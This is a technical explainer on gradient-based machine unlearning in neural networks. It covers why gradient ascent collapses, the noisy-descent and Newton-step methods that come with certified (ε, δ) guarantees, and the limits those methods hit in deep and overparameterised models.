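# Gradient-based unlearning in neural networks: methods beyond gradient ascent and what each one optimises

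## What unlearning asks for, and why gradient ascent fails

Machine unlearning aims to remove the effect of particular training examples from a trained model. Interest in it grew out of data protection law. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, lets people demand that a company erase their personal data, and researchers began to ask what that means for models trained on the data. Copyright holders and people worried about dangerous knowledge have since made similar requests. Gradient-based unlearning methods continue training the model with the usual procedure but a different objective, until it behaves as if it had never been trained on the examples.

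### What training leaves in the weights

A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights. Training sets them by repeating one small step. The network makes predictions on a batch of examples, and a loss function turns those predictions into a single number, which is high when the predictions are bad. The gradient of the loss is the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the loss fastest. Gradient descent moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

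$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta)$$

Here θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss and η for the size of the step.

For a language model, the examples are passages of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position the network gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results. If p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, the loss at that position is −log p, which is 0 when p = 1, 0.69 when p = 0.5, and 4.6 when p = 0.01. Training on a passage lowers the sum of these losses, which makes the passage more probable under the model.

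Deleting a row from a database deletes the record, but a neural network doesn't store each training example in its own place. Each example changes a large share of the weights, later examples change the same weights again, and the direction of each later change depends on the earlier ones. A company can therefore erase a customer's file from its disks and still have a model that completes the customer's address. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that there is no clean way to find one example in a model's parameters and remove it. Deleting an example from the training set is easy, but it only helps a model trained afterwards.

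### The retrained model as the standard

The *forget set* is the training examples whose influence someone wants to remove. The *retain set* is the rest of the training data, or a sample of it, whose influence should stay. The *retrained model* is a model trained from the start without the forget set. An unlearning method succeeds to the extent that its result behaves like the retrained model. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) writes this as a minimisation, in which the method should find the output distribution closest to the retrained model's among those it can reach.

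This standard still leaves the forgotten text with a modest probability, because a retrained model knows grammar, common facts and whatever the retain set shares with the forget set. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this in a small Llama model trained without the forget set. At the position in each forgotten answer where the model was least certain, the paper compared the right token with the most likely alternative. The average gap in log-probability was 4.01, which makes the right token about 55 times less likely than the alternative. A method that lowers the right token's probability to one in a billion has therefore suppressed it far more than retraining would.

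One way to meet the standard is *exact unlearning*, which produces a model from the same distribution as retraining without the deleted data. (Training involves random choices, so retraining could produce a range of models.) Retraining from scratch qualifies, but it repeats all the computation. So does SISA, in which the developer splits the data into parts, saves checkpoints during training and, after a deletion request, repeats only the training that the deleted example affected. But the developer has to set this up before training begins. Bogen and colleagues name Llama 3 405B, Meta's large open model, as one for which it is too late.

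*Approximate unlearning* changes the existing weights and accepts some difference from the retrained model. Some methods have a proof that bounds this difference, usually in the form of (ε, δ)-unlearning, a guarantee that the released model is statistically almost indistinguishable from a retrained one. Most methods for large language models have no such proof, and there is usually no retrained model to compare them with. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) attributes the lack of a retrained model to the scale of the training data and to outside auditors' lack of access to it. Researchers avoid this problem by keeping the task small. TOFU, a benchmark that Maini and colleagues released in 2024, starts from a model fine-tuned on biographies of 200 fictitious authors. Retraining then means repeating the fine-tuning without some of the authors, which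 takes little compute.

### Different aims need different evidence

*Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) lists three recurring motives in the literature, which are privacy law, copyright, and the removal of hazardous knowledge. Evidence sufficient to show that unlearning has worked for one purpose can be irrelevant to another.

A privacy request concerns data. The person wants their record to stop influencing the model, whether or not the model ever printed it. A proof, or a close match with the retrained model, speaks to that. A model that has merely stopped printing the record may still carry it in its weights. (Lawyers have not settled whether Article 17 reaches trained models at all, Bogen and colleagues note.)

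Copyright mostly concerns a model's outputs. United States law protects a work's expression but not its facts or ideas, so the question is whether the model produces something "substantially similar" to the protected work. Testers can prompt for protected passages and measure the overlap. Even perfect deletion of the work from the training data doesn't guarantee that the model won't produce something similar. Bogen and colleagues describe CommonCanvas, an image generator that could draw Mickey Mouse on request even though its only training pictures of him came from personal photographs.

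Hazardous knowledge is harder to unlearn because it need not sit in any one document. A model may assemble a dangerous procedure from many harmless texts, which leaves no obvious forget set. The goal is to stop a determined person from getting the knowledge out of the model, so the evidence has to come from determined attempts to do so, including attempts to train the knowledge back in. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) judge that stopping the output is enough to prevent verbatim copying of protected text, but that hazardous knowledge calls for a model equivalent to one retrained without the forget set. By Bogen and colleagues' reasoning, even that may not be enough, since the retrained model keeps whatever it can infer from the remaining data. Researchers also dispute whether today's approximate methods remove knowledge or only suppress it.

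### Gradient ascent

If descent on an example put its influence into the weights, the obvious idea is to run the step backwards. Gradient ascent does this on the forget set alone:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\nabla_\theta L_f(\theta), \qquad L_f(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

The sum runs over every token x_t in the forget passages, and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. Only the sign differs from ordinary training.

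Researchers had already used gradient ascent for unlearning in classifiers when Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022) first tried it on language models, in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*. They took GPT-Neo models of three sizes and 200-token passages that the models had memorised, and ran ascent until the models reproduced the passages no better than text they had never seen. When the largest model, with 2.7 billion weights, unlearned 32 passages, its tendency to reproduce ten-token stretches of them fell from 70.4% to 1.6%, while its average accuracy on nine standard tests fell only from 52.3% to 51.9%. By their estimate, this took 3.5 million times less computation than retraining. The smallest model, with 125 million weights, fared worse, and its score on dialogue tasks dropped from 9.4 to 2.6. Unlearning 128 passages at once made models of every size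 lose much of their general ability, but unlearning the same passages in four batches of 32 did almost no harm.

### The derivative

The reason for this fragility is visible in one derivative. Write z for the logit of the correct token. Then log p equals z minus the logarithm of the sum of all the exponentiated logits. Differentiating the first part with respect to z gives 1, and differentiating the second gives p, so

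$$\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial z} = 1 - p$$

For any other token v, the derivative is minus that token's probability. Cha, Cho and colleagues (2024) use these two derivatives in *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* to explain how gradient ascent works. Each step pushes the correct token's logit down in proportion to 1 − p and every other token's logit up in proportion to its current probability, without selecting a particular replacement.

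| Probability p of the correct token | Loss, −log p | Push on its logit, 1 − p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| 0.0001 | 9.21 | 0.9999 |

Gradient ascent starts at the top of this table and moves down it. A memorised token at p = 0.99 gets a push of 0.01, so the tokens that ascent should erase hardly move at first, while a token in the same passage that the model never learned to predict, at p = 0.01, gets a push 99 times as large. Once the probability of the memorised tokens starts to fall, the push on them grows, and it stays near its maximum long after the model has stopped predicting them. Ordinary training moves up the table and settles down because the push fades as p approaches 1. *Stable Forgetting* (2025) identifies this asymmetry as the source of a persistent destabilising force.

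Gradient ascent also has no point at which to stop, because the loss −log p has no upper bound. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) attributes the gibberish that ascent produces to this missing bound, since nothing in the objective rewards keeping any part of the original model. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) show that, in a simple linear classifier, an example that has already been unlearned still moves the weights by a constant amount at every step, so the model's distance from the original grows linearly with the number of steps.

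### Right for one step

*Loss is Not Behavior* (Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail, 2026) splits the full training loss into a retain part R and a forget part F. Training ideally ends where the gradient of R + F is zero. The gradients of R and F are then equal and opposite, so a step up on F is the same as a step down on R. The first step of gradient ascent therefore moves in the same direction as retraining by descent on R, at least to the extent that training reached a minimum. After that step, the two paths separate. Descent on R would stop at the retrained model, whereas ascent on F does not take R into account and keeps going.

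*Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves that a single ascent step successfully unlearns a training point, by a formal criterion and under certain assumptions, in linear predictors and small two-layer networks. Practical unlearning takes many steps, which the proof does not cover.

Over many steps, the overlap between the forget and retain sets starts to matter. Their examples share vocabulary, style and facts, so a change that worsens predictions on one set also worsens them on the other. Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, studied this in logistic regression, where a simple correlation between the sets is enough to cause this problem. Even when ascent was combined with descent on the retain set, the iterations moved steadily away from the retrained model. They could end up further from it than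 the original model was, in which case doing nothing would have been better.

### Collapse

Gradient ascent fails faster and more visibly on language models. Zhang and colleagues ran plain ascent on TOFU, with 5% of the fictitious authors as the forget set. Model utility, the benchmark's combined score for what the model should still be able to do, quickly fell to zero. Forget quality, which measures how closely the model resembles a retrained one on the forgotten material, rose briefly and then dropped too. They called this catastrophic collapse. Yin and colleagues saw the loss on retain data explode within tens of steps and recorded a model utility of 0.000. They left ascent out of their comparison of fourteen methods, calling it "a degenerate boundary case, not a method".

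Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a model that guessed uniformly among 50,000 tokens would score 50,000. Shankar and colleagues cite an experiment by Pang and colleagues in which plain ascent on text from Harry Potter raised the perplexity of a model with 2.7 billion weights to near 10^71. A score that far above blind guessing means the model had become extremely confident in wrong tokens.

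The common remedy is to stop the ascent in time. Jang and colleagues used their comparison to unseen text to decide when to stop, and according to *Stable Forgetting*, the ascent baselines on TOFU depend on early stopping and on picking the best checkpoint afterwards. A natural point to stop is when the loss on the forget set equals the retrained model's. Zhao and colleagues tuned several gradient-based methods to match that loss on a small network for recognising handwritten digits, with one class of digit to forget, and repeated the runs with ten random seeds. The methods still gave very different outputs on the forgotten digits, and they could all differ substantially from the retrained model. Many different models have the same forget loss, so matching the retrained model's loss does not ensure that the result behaves like the retrained model.

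### What a better method can change

Gradient ascent combines several design choices, and later methods change them more or less separately. The loss need not be the negated training loss; it can be one whose gradient shrinks as p falls. Ascent also specifies what the model should stop predicting but not what it should predict instead. Some methods add a target, which Qiu and colleagues classify as a particular text, a probability distribution over next tokens, or a pattern of activity inside the network. Ascent uses only the forget set. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives a general objective that adds a retain term with an adjustable coefficient, and some methods train on the retain set alone. Finally, plain ascent can change any weight in the network, but a designer can restrict the change to a few layers or to a small set of added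 weights.

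## Descent on the remaining data with added noise

In *Descent-to-Delete*, Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2020) delete a record by removing it from the dataset and running ordinary gradient descent on the remaining data, starting from the current weights. They then add a little random noise to the weights before publishing them. Gradient ascent, by contrast, trains only on the forget set.

Training on the full dataset leaves the weights where the gradients from all the records cancel out. Once a record is deleted, the remaining gradients no longer cancel, so descent moves the weights until they do. The models that Neel and colleagues study have only one such point, so retraining from scratch without the record would end there too.

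### What the guarantee promises

Neel and colleagues compare probability distributions over models, because both retraining and unlearning involve chance. Call two random outcomes X and Y (ε, δ)-indistinguishable if, for every set S of possible outcomes,

$$\Pr[X \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[Y \in S] + \delta \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr[Y \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[X \in S] + \delta$$

The condition comes from differential privacy, the study of how much a published result reveals about any one person in the data. Here X is the model published after unlearning, and Y is the one published after retraining. S is anything an observer could test, such as "the model predicts this patient's illness with more than 90% confidence". If ε = 1, δ = 0.00001 and 1% of retrained models would pass the test, then at most 2.72% of unlearned models can pass it.

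An algorithm satisfies (ε, δ)-unlearning if this holds for every dataset and after every request in a sequence of any length. Requests may add records as well as delete them. The condition applies to the published weights, so it also covers anything computed from them. In the survey *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning*, Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues (2022) state a similar but weaker condition for a model's prediction on a given input.

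### The assumptions

The loss of the weights θ on a record z is f_z(θ), and the average loss over a dataset D of n records is f_D(θ). The main theorem requires every f_z to have the following properties.

- *Strong convexity*, with constant m > 0. The loss curves upwards in every direction, at least as sharply as a bowl of curvature m. For any two settings of the weights and any t between 0 and 1,

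$$f_z(t\theta_1 + (1-t)\theta_2) \le t f_z(\theta_1) + (1-t) f_z(\theta_2) - \tfrac{m}{2}\,t(1-t)\,\lVert\theta_1-\theta_2\rVert^2$$

- *Smoothness*, with constant M. The gradient cannot change abruptly: ‖∇f_z(θ₁) − ∇f_z(θ₂)‖ ≤ M‖θ₁ − θ₂‖.
- *Lipschitz continuity*, with constant L. The loss changes by at most L per unit of distance, so no single record can pull on the weights with a force greater than L.

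Logistic regression with a squared penalty on the weights meets these conditions within a bounded region, but deep networks don't. The first condition, strong convexity, matters most because it means the loss has exactly one lowest point.

### The algorithm

Initial training is plain gradient descent for T steps. If a step leaves the allowed region of weights, the algorithm moves back to the nearest point inside it. Each later request then goes as follows:

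1. Add the record to the dataset or delete it.
2. Load the weights that the previous request left behind.
3. Take I steps of gradient descent on the updated dataset, with step size 2/(M + m).
4. Store the result, and publish a copy with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every weight.

Every step uses all the remaining records, so a request costs about n × I gradient computations.

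### Why it works

The first part of the proof bounds how far one deletion can move the lowest point. Let θ* be the lowest point with the record z, and θ′ the lowest point without it. On the remaining records θ′ does at least as well as θ*, so if it does worse on the full dataset, z must be responsible. But z makes up only 1/n of the average, and its loss changes by at most L per unit of distance. Therefore

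$$f_D(\theta') - f_D(\theta^*) \le \tfrac{L}{n}\,\lVert\theta'-\theta^*\rVert$$

Strong convexity pushes the other way. Anything at a distance from the lowest point must have a noticeably higher loss:

$$f_D(\theta') - f_D(\theta^*) \ge \tfrac{m}{2}\,\lVert\theta'-\theta^*\rVert^2$$

Both can hold only if ‖θ′ − θ*‖ ≤ 2L/(mn), so the larger the dataset, the less one record can shift the minimiser.

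Next comes the descent. On a smooth and strongly convex loss, each step multiplies the distance to the lowest point by at most

$$\gamma = \frac{M-m}{M+m}$$

so I steps multiply it by at most γ^I. Errors from earlier requests don't pile up. Suppose the last request left the weights at a distance e from its lowest point. The new request moves the lowest point by at most 4L/(mn), where the 4 replaces the 2 because Neel and colleagues let the dataset shrink to half its original size. Descent then leaves a distance of at most γ^I(e + 4L/(mn)). Setting this equal to e gives a ceiling that no number of requests can break:

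$$e \le \frac{4L}{mn}\cdot\frac{\gamma^{I}}{1-\gamma^{I}}$$

A model retrained for long enough lies within the same distance of the same point, so the unlearned and retrained weights are at most Δ apart, where Δ is twice that distance.

Two different points remain distinguishable however close they are, and that is why the algorithm needs noise. Consider two Gaussian clouds of width σ with centres at most Δ apart. For any δ they are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable with

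$$\varepsilon = \frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\sqrt{2\log(1/\delta)}$$

Solving for σ gives the noise level in the theorem:

$$\sigma = \frac{4\sqrt{2}\,L\,\gamma^{I}}{mn\,(1-\gamma^{I})\left(\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)+\varepsilon}-\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)}\right)}$$

The retrained model in this comparison gets the same noise, so the guarantee is that a noisy unlearned model resembles a noisy retrained one. The noise lowers the quality of both.

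### A worked example

With L = 1, m = 0.1, M = 1, n = 10,000, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, one deletion moves the lowest point by at most 2/(0.1 × 10,000) = 0.002. The shrinking factor is γ = 0.9/1.1 ≈ 0.818, so each step removes at least 18% of the remaining distance to the lowest point. The last bracket in the formula for σ is √12.513 − √11.513 ≈ 0.1443, so σ has to be about 4.9 times the gap it must mask.

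| Steps per request, I | γ^I | Largest gap Δ | Noise per weight, σ | Loss added by the noise, 100 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.818 | 0.036 | 0.176 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 0.367 | 0.0046 | 0.023 | 0.026 |
| 10 | 0.134 | 0.0012 | 0.0061 | 0.0019 |
| 20 | 0.018 | 0.00015 | 0.00072 | 0.000026 |

The last column is an upper bound on the average increase in training loss, ½Mσ² per weight. Going from 5 steps to 20 takes four times as much computation and cuts this bound by a factor of about 1,000.

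Every weight gets its own noise, so with d weights the noise moves the model a total distance of about σ√d. After 5 steps this is 0.23 for 100 weights and 23 for a million. A loss with L = 1 and m = 0.1 can satisfy both conditions only in a region at most 2L/m = 20 across, so with a million weights the noise would move the model out of the region. The theorem's bound on the excess loss therefore grows in proportion to d, and it falls in inverse proportion to n².

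### The cost compared with retraining

The theorem requires the initial training to run for T ≥ I + log(Dmn/2L)/log(1/γ) steps, where I is the number of steps per deletion and D is the width of the allowed region. With D = 20, initial training takes 51 steps when I = 5 and 66 when I = 20. Deletion therefore takes roughly a tenth as many steps as initial training in the first case and a third as many in the second. The relative gain shrinks because a good starting point saves a fixed number of steps (46 here).

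Neel and colleagues also use a comparison that is less favourable to their own method, in which retraining only has to match the loss of the noisy model that the deletion algorithm publishes. Leaving out constants, this takes I + log(εn/√d) steps, against I for the deletion. The saving is the logarithm, which is 6.9 for the example with 100 weights. It grows slowly with the size of the dataset and vanishes when √d reaches εn, at 100 million weights in the example, because the noise then makes the published model so poor that retraining could match it just as quickly.

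### Secret state

This version of the algorithm keeps a public set of weights with added noise and a secret set without it. It starts from the secret set when it handles the next deletion request. Only the public set satisfies the guarantee, so anyone who broke into the company's servers could find weights that still carry traces of a deleted record. Neel and colleagues call an unlearning algorithm *perfect* if everything it stores satisfies the guarantee.

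The perfect version of Descent-to-Delete discards the precise weights and starts each request from the published ones, so it has to undo its own earlier noise as well as the shift from the deletion. The i-th request takes I steps, where I has a required minimum, plus a number of extra steps that grows like log log i. In the worked example with 100 weights, the minimum I is 34. The first request then takes 49 steps and the millionth takes 52, compared with 80 for a training run that meets the same theorem.

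The secret state can also let people learn deleted data without breaking into a server. Chourasia and Shah (2023) point out in *Forget Unlearning* that the guarantee covers one published model at a time, while an observer can collect every model published after a deletion. They prove that some algorithms with a secret state satisfy the definition at every release and still reveal a deleted record completely over a long enough series of releases.

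Their theorem shows that the definition allows such leaks, but not that Descent-to-Delete leaks this way. For strongly convex losses, the record's effect on the secret weights shrinks by a factor of γ^I with each later request, because if all other requests are the same, the steps are identical whether or not the record ever existed. With 5 steps per request, all the later releases together increase the total shift available to an attacker by less than 8% over the first release alone.

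A second objection applies even to exact retraining. People may decide to delete their data because of what a published model shows. Chourasia and Shah give a toy example in which the "model" is the sum of the records. One dataset is {−2, −1, 2} and another is {−2, 1, 2}. If the published sum is negative, everyone with a negative record asks for deletion; otherwise everyone with a positive record does. The first dataset then leaves a sum of 2 and the second leaves −2. An observer who knows how people react can tell from the final sum alone whether the middle record was −1 or 1, even though the deletion was perfect. Chourasia and Shah conclude that protecting deleted records requires privacy for the remaining ones too. Neel and colleagues prove that their basic algorithms stay close to retraining even when requests depend on earlier models, but in this example retraining itself reveals the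 record.

Noise helps against an observer who compares the models from before and after a deletion. If both models are exact, the difference between them can reveal the deleted record. Descent-to-Delete adds fresh noise to both models before publishing them, and Neel and colleagues show that the pair is (2ε, 2δ)-differentially private.

### Strong and weak unlearning

A company may receive deletion requests for years. Neel and colleagues call an unlearning algorithm *strong* if its accuracy doesn't depend on the number of earlier requests and the computation for the i-th request grows at most like log i. A *weak* algorithm also keeps its accuracy, but its computation per request grows like a power of i. Both versions described so far are strong. According to the paper, all earlier methods were weak, including a Newton-step method for linear and logistic regression whose error grows with every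 update.

The distinction matters when the loss is convex but not strongly convex. Such a loss can be flat at the bottom, so deleting one record could move its lowest point a long way. Adding a penalty, (m/2)‖θ‖², makes the loss strongly convex. A larger m makes deletions easier to hide but pulls the weights further from the best fit, so Neel and colleagues choose m to balance these two effects.

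| Version | Steps for request i | Excess training loss | Steps to retrain to the same loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex, secret state | I | d e^(−I) / (ε²n²) | I + log(εn/√d) |
| Strongly convex, perfect | I plus a term in log log i | d e^(−I) / (ε²n²) | I + log(εn/√d) |
| Convex with penalty, strong | I | (√d / (εnI))^(2/5) | (εnI/√d)^(2/5) |
| Convex with penalty, weak | i² I | (√d / (εn√I))^(1/2) | (εn√I/√d)^(1/2) |

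The table, which leaves out constants, shows how much the theory depends on curvature. Ten times as much data cuts the bound on the excess loss by a factor of 100 in the strongly convex case, but by only about 2.5 in the strong version with a penalty. The weak version raises that factor to 3.2, but its hundredth request takes 10,000 times as much computation as its first. With n = 10,000, d = 100, ε = 1 and I = 1, retraining to the same loss takes less computation than the weak version from the sixth request on. Neither version with a penalty is perfect, and the authors could not get a useful perfect version from their techniques.

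A distributed version for models with many weights draws a random sample from the data with replacement, splits it into K parts, trains a separate model on each, and publishes the average of the K models with added noise. A deletion affects only the few parts that contain the record. With 10,000 sampled records in 100 parts, a descent step on one part takes a hundredth of the computation of a step on the whole sample, so the same amount of computation allows far more steps on the affected parts. The algorithm must also replace deleted records at random so that each part remains a fair sample of the current data. The proof needs further smoothness conditions and assumes that requests don't depend on the published models.

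### Too much noise

The worked example used m = 0.1, but m can be much smaller in practice. It often comes entirely from the penalty, and the penalty that gives the best predictions can be tiny. With m = 0.0001 and everything else unchanged, the bound on the shift from one deletion rises from 0.002 to 2, and descent needs about 3,500 steps to halve the distance to the minimiser.

Heinzler, Malihi and Sanyal (2026) tested this regime in *Less Noise, Same Certificate*, training classifiers on handwritten digits and other data with penalties from 0.1 down to 0.00001. For small penalties, the original noise formula often left the classifier close to random guessing. They argue that the formula adds more noise than unlearning needs. Differential privacy has to hide differences between any two neighbouring datasets, so it must assume the worst possible data. Unlearning only compares two models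 that share the same retain set, so the noise can depend on how sharply the loss on those records curves, which is usually more than in the worst case. With this calibration, Descent-to-Delete came close to the accuracy of retraining under the same (ε, δ). However, noise fitted to the retained records may not protect their privacy.

In *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees*, Benarroch, Atif and Cappé (2026) trained logistic regression on features of handwritten digits and made 50 requests to delete one record each, with ε = 0.5. Descent-to-Delete needed about 340 steps per request, partly because of the shape of the loss. The ratio M/m was about 51, so shrinking a distance by a factor of e takes about 25 steps, against 5 in the worked example.

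Their own method also runs noisy descent on the remaining data, and it reached about the same accuracy with 5 steps. It can do so because it proves a different guarantee. Descent-to-Delete compares each model with one retrained without any of the records deleted so far. Benarroch and colleagues compare it with the model that the same history of requests would have produced if just the latest group of records had never been in the data. This standard is reasonable when people request deletion independently, but it fails when their requests are linked. In a deliberately hard test, Benarroch and colleagues split one person's 16 mislabelled images across 8 requests and certified each separately. An attacker could then detect the person's past presence at up to 3.1 times the certified level.

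### Beyond the training loss and convex models

The accuracy part of the theorem concerns the loss on the retain set, but users care about data the model hasn't seen. *The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* (2024) shows that, under standard assumptions, a bound on the loss over the retain set implies a bound on the expected loss over new data.

Regehr, Kamath and Lowy (2026) work out the size of that error in *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses*. If an adversary chooses k of n records to delete, retraining from scratch has an excess error on new data of order 1/n + (k/n)². The first term comes from the finite sample and the second from losing the deleted records. With 10,000 records, the two are equal at 100 deletions. Starting from the old weights and descending on the remaining data achieves the same rate with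 somewhat less computation. They also prove that, under these assumptions, no (ε, δ)-unlearning method can improve on retraining's error by more than a constant factor until ε is about as large as the number of weights, where the guarantee is extremely weak.

The theory falls much further short for deep networks. Their losses are not convex, so the unlearned and retrained models have no single minimum in common, and the bound 2L/(mn) does not apply. A large network can also fit its whole training set almost perfectly. The gradient on the retain set is then close to zero before unlearning begins, so descent barely moves the weights away from what they learned from the deleted records.

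Researchers nevertheless routinely use the same procedure on deep networks as a baseline called fine-tuning, usually without the noise and with small random batches in place of the full dataset. In *Descend or Rewind?*, Mu and Klabjan (2025) prove a guarantee for the random-batch version, but only for strongly convex losses and small enough deletions, and part of the required noise remains however many steps the algorithm takes. They also tested the procedure on two neural networks. On a network that classified faces, the weights hardly moved and performance barely changed, which suggests that training had already stalled at a flat point. On a smaller network that predicted the length of hospital stays, descent moved the weights away from both the original model and the retrained one, and performance improved on all the data, including the records that the model was supposed to forget.

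## Carrying the guarantee to deep networks

Descent-to-Delete approaches the minimum of the loss on the remaining data in many small gradient steps. A Newton step also uses the curvature of the loss and can cover nearly the whole distance at once. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) uses a Newton step to remove data from linear classifiers, with the same kind of (ε, δ) guarantee.

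### One Newton step

The Hessian is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the gradient for weight i changes as weight j changes. With a single weight, it is one number, the curvature.

Suppose training on all the records ended at the lowest point θ*, where the total gradient is zero. If the record to be deleted contributes a gradient g there, the other records must contribute −g. Write H for the Hessian of the remaining loss at θ*. Close to θ*, the gradient of the remaining loss is approximately −g + H(θ − θ*), and this reaches zero at

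$$\theta^- = \theta^* + H^{-1} g$$

which is the update that Guo and colleagues use. Statisticians have long known the term H⁻¹g as the influence function of a data point.

A model with a single parameter θ shows what the Hessian adds. If the loss on a record z is ½(θ − z)², training finds the mean, so the records 1, 2 and 6 give θ* = 3. At θ*, the loss on the record 6 has gradient g = 3 − 6 = −3, and the two remaining records have a total curvature of 2, so the update gives 3 − 3/2 = 1.5, which is the mean of 1 and 2. Gradient ascent on the record 6 moves θ in the same direction, to 3 − 3η, but reaches 1.5 only if η is ½. The inverse Hessian sets the step size, and in a model with many weights it sets a different one for each direction.

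The answer is exact here, as in any least-squares regression, because a squared loss has the same curvature everywhere. In logistic regression the curvature changes as the weights move, so the Hessian at θ* is slightly wrong by the time the weights reach θ⁻, and some gradient is left over. For n records with inputs of length at most 1 and a penalty of strength λ on the weights, Guo and colleagues bound the size of this leftover gradient by 1/(λ²(n − 1)). Ten times as much data cuts the bound by a factor of about ten, but a penalty ten times weaker raises it a hundredfold.

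When a model is large, a second Newton step brings its weights much closer to the retrained weights. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) covers models whose number of weights p grows with the number of records. The distance to the retrained weights shrinks like p^(−0.5) after one step and like p^(−1.5) after two, so a model with 100 times as many weights has an error 10 times smaller after one step and 1,000 times smaller after two.

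### Hiding the leftover

As in Descent-to-Delete, even a tiny leftover in the weights can reveal the deleted record. Guo and colleagues illustrate this with a linear regression that has one record per weight. Record i has an input of 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, and its target is i. When training starts from zero weights, weight 3 becomes non-zero only if record 3 is in the data. If a removal method leaves that weight at 0.001 instead of 0, anyone who reads the weights can tell that the model was trained on record 3.

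Guo and colleagues therefore add randomness before training by adding a term b·θ to the loss, where b is a random Gaussian vector. If a removal leaves a gradient u, the resulting weights exactly minimise the loss with b replaced by b − u. An observer who doesn't know b can hardly tell these weights from the exact minimiser for b, provided u is small compared with the typical size of b.

So if each entry of b has standard deviation σ, the guarantee holds as long as the leftover gradients add up to no more than σε/√(2 log(1.5/δ)), which is 0.23σ for ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001. The algorithm adds up a computable bound on each removal's leftover and retrains from scratch once the sum exceeds this limit. In Descent-to-Delete, by contrast, errors from earlier requests fade. A larger σ allows more removals but makes the classifier worse. On a task of classifying a million photographs by scene, allowing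 more than 10,000 removals at ε = 1 reduced accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%. Each removal took 0.48 seconds, against 124 seconds for retraining.

That test used a deep network only to convert photographs into features. Another group had trained the network on public images, and the removal changed only the linear classifier on top. A feature network trained on private data needs its own privacy guarantee, whose ε and δ add to those of the classifier. Guo and colleagues tested this combination on photographs of house numbers. At a total ε of about 0.1, it reached 71.2% accuracy, while a network trained entirely under differential privacy reached 22.7%. They state that their method does not support removal from models with non-convex losses.

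### Curvature without a guarantee

The Hessian is also too big for most networks. For a language model with 7 billion weights it would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SOUL*, kept only the diagonal, which holds one curvature per weight and ignores how weights interact. They borrowed an optimiser called Sophia that estimates this diagonal during training and updates the weights by

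$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\bar g}{\max(a\,h,\;b)},\,1\right)$$

Here ḡ is a running average of the gradient, h is a running average of the estimated curvatures, and a and b are constants. The clip function caps the absolute value of each entry at 1, so that a weight with almost no curvature doesn't take a very large step. Jia and colleagues used this update for ascent on the forget set and descent on the retain set. They repeated it over several passes because a single influence-function step had worked poorly on TOFU.

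The choice of optimiser made a large difference when ascent on the forget set was combined with descent on the retain set, but little difference with the Negative Preference Optimization loss of Zhang and colleagues. In a Llama model with 7 billion weights that had learned the TOFU biographies, accuracy on the forget set started at 85%. Combined ascent and descent lowered it to 73% with an ordinary optimiser, with retain accuracy ending at 77%, and to 10% with Sophia, with retain accuracy ending at 72%. With Negative Preference Optimization, forget accuracy was 16% with either optimiser.

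These results measure suppression, and a retrained model would look different. The model unlearned by ascent and descent with Sophia printed a row of opening brackets when asked about a forgotten author. A test that tries to recognise training text scored 0.22 on this model, where 0.5 is chance. A score that far below chance still marks the forgotten text as unusual. Jia and colleagues report a forget quality of 1.00 for this model, but they compute it as one minus a p-value for the difference between forget-set and retain-set answers. Unlike TOFU's own score, it therefore does not measure resemblance to a retrained model.

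### When many settings fit perfectly

Newton's step needs a single lowest point to aim at. A large network usually has far more weights than it needs to fit its training data, so many different settings of the weights fit every example perfectly. Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2025), in *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization*, prove that this defeats a whole family of methods. They consider every update of the form

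$$\theta^* - P_r\nabla L_r(\theta^*) + P_f\nabla L_f(\theta^*) + \xi$$

where L_r and L_f are the losses on the retain set and the forget set, ξ is random noise with mean zero, and P_r and P_f are matrices that may rescale a gradient but not reverse it. Descent on the retain set, ascent on the forget set and the Newton step all have this form. If the model fits every example exactly, and a perfect fit is where the loss is lowest, both gradients are zero. The update then returns the old weights plus noise.

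The regression with one record per weight shows how this happens. Without a penalty, training from zero gives the weights 1, 2, 3 and so on. After record 3 is deleted, no remaining record's prediction depends on weight 3, and the loss on those records is zero with no gradient. The model also still predicts record 3 perfectly, so gradient ascent on that record has no gradient to follow either, and weight 3 stays at 3. The old weights already minimise the remaining loss, so minimising this loss can't be the definition of success.

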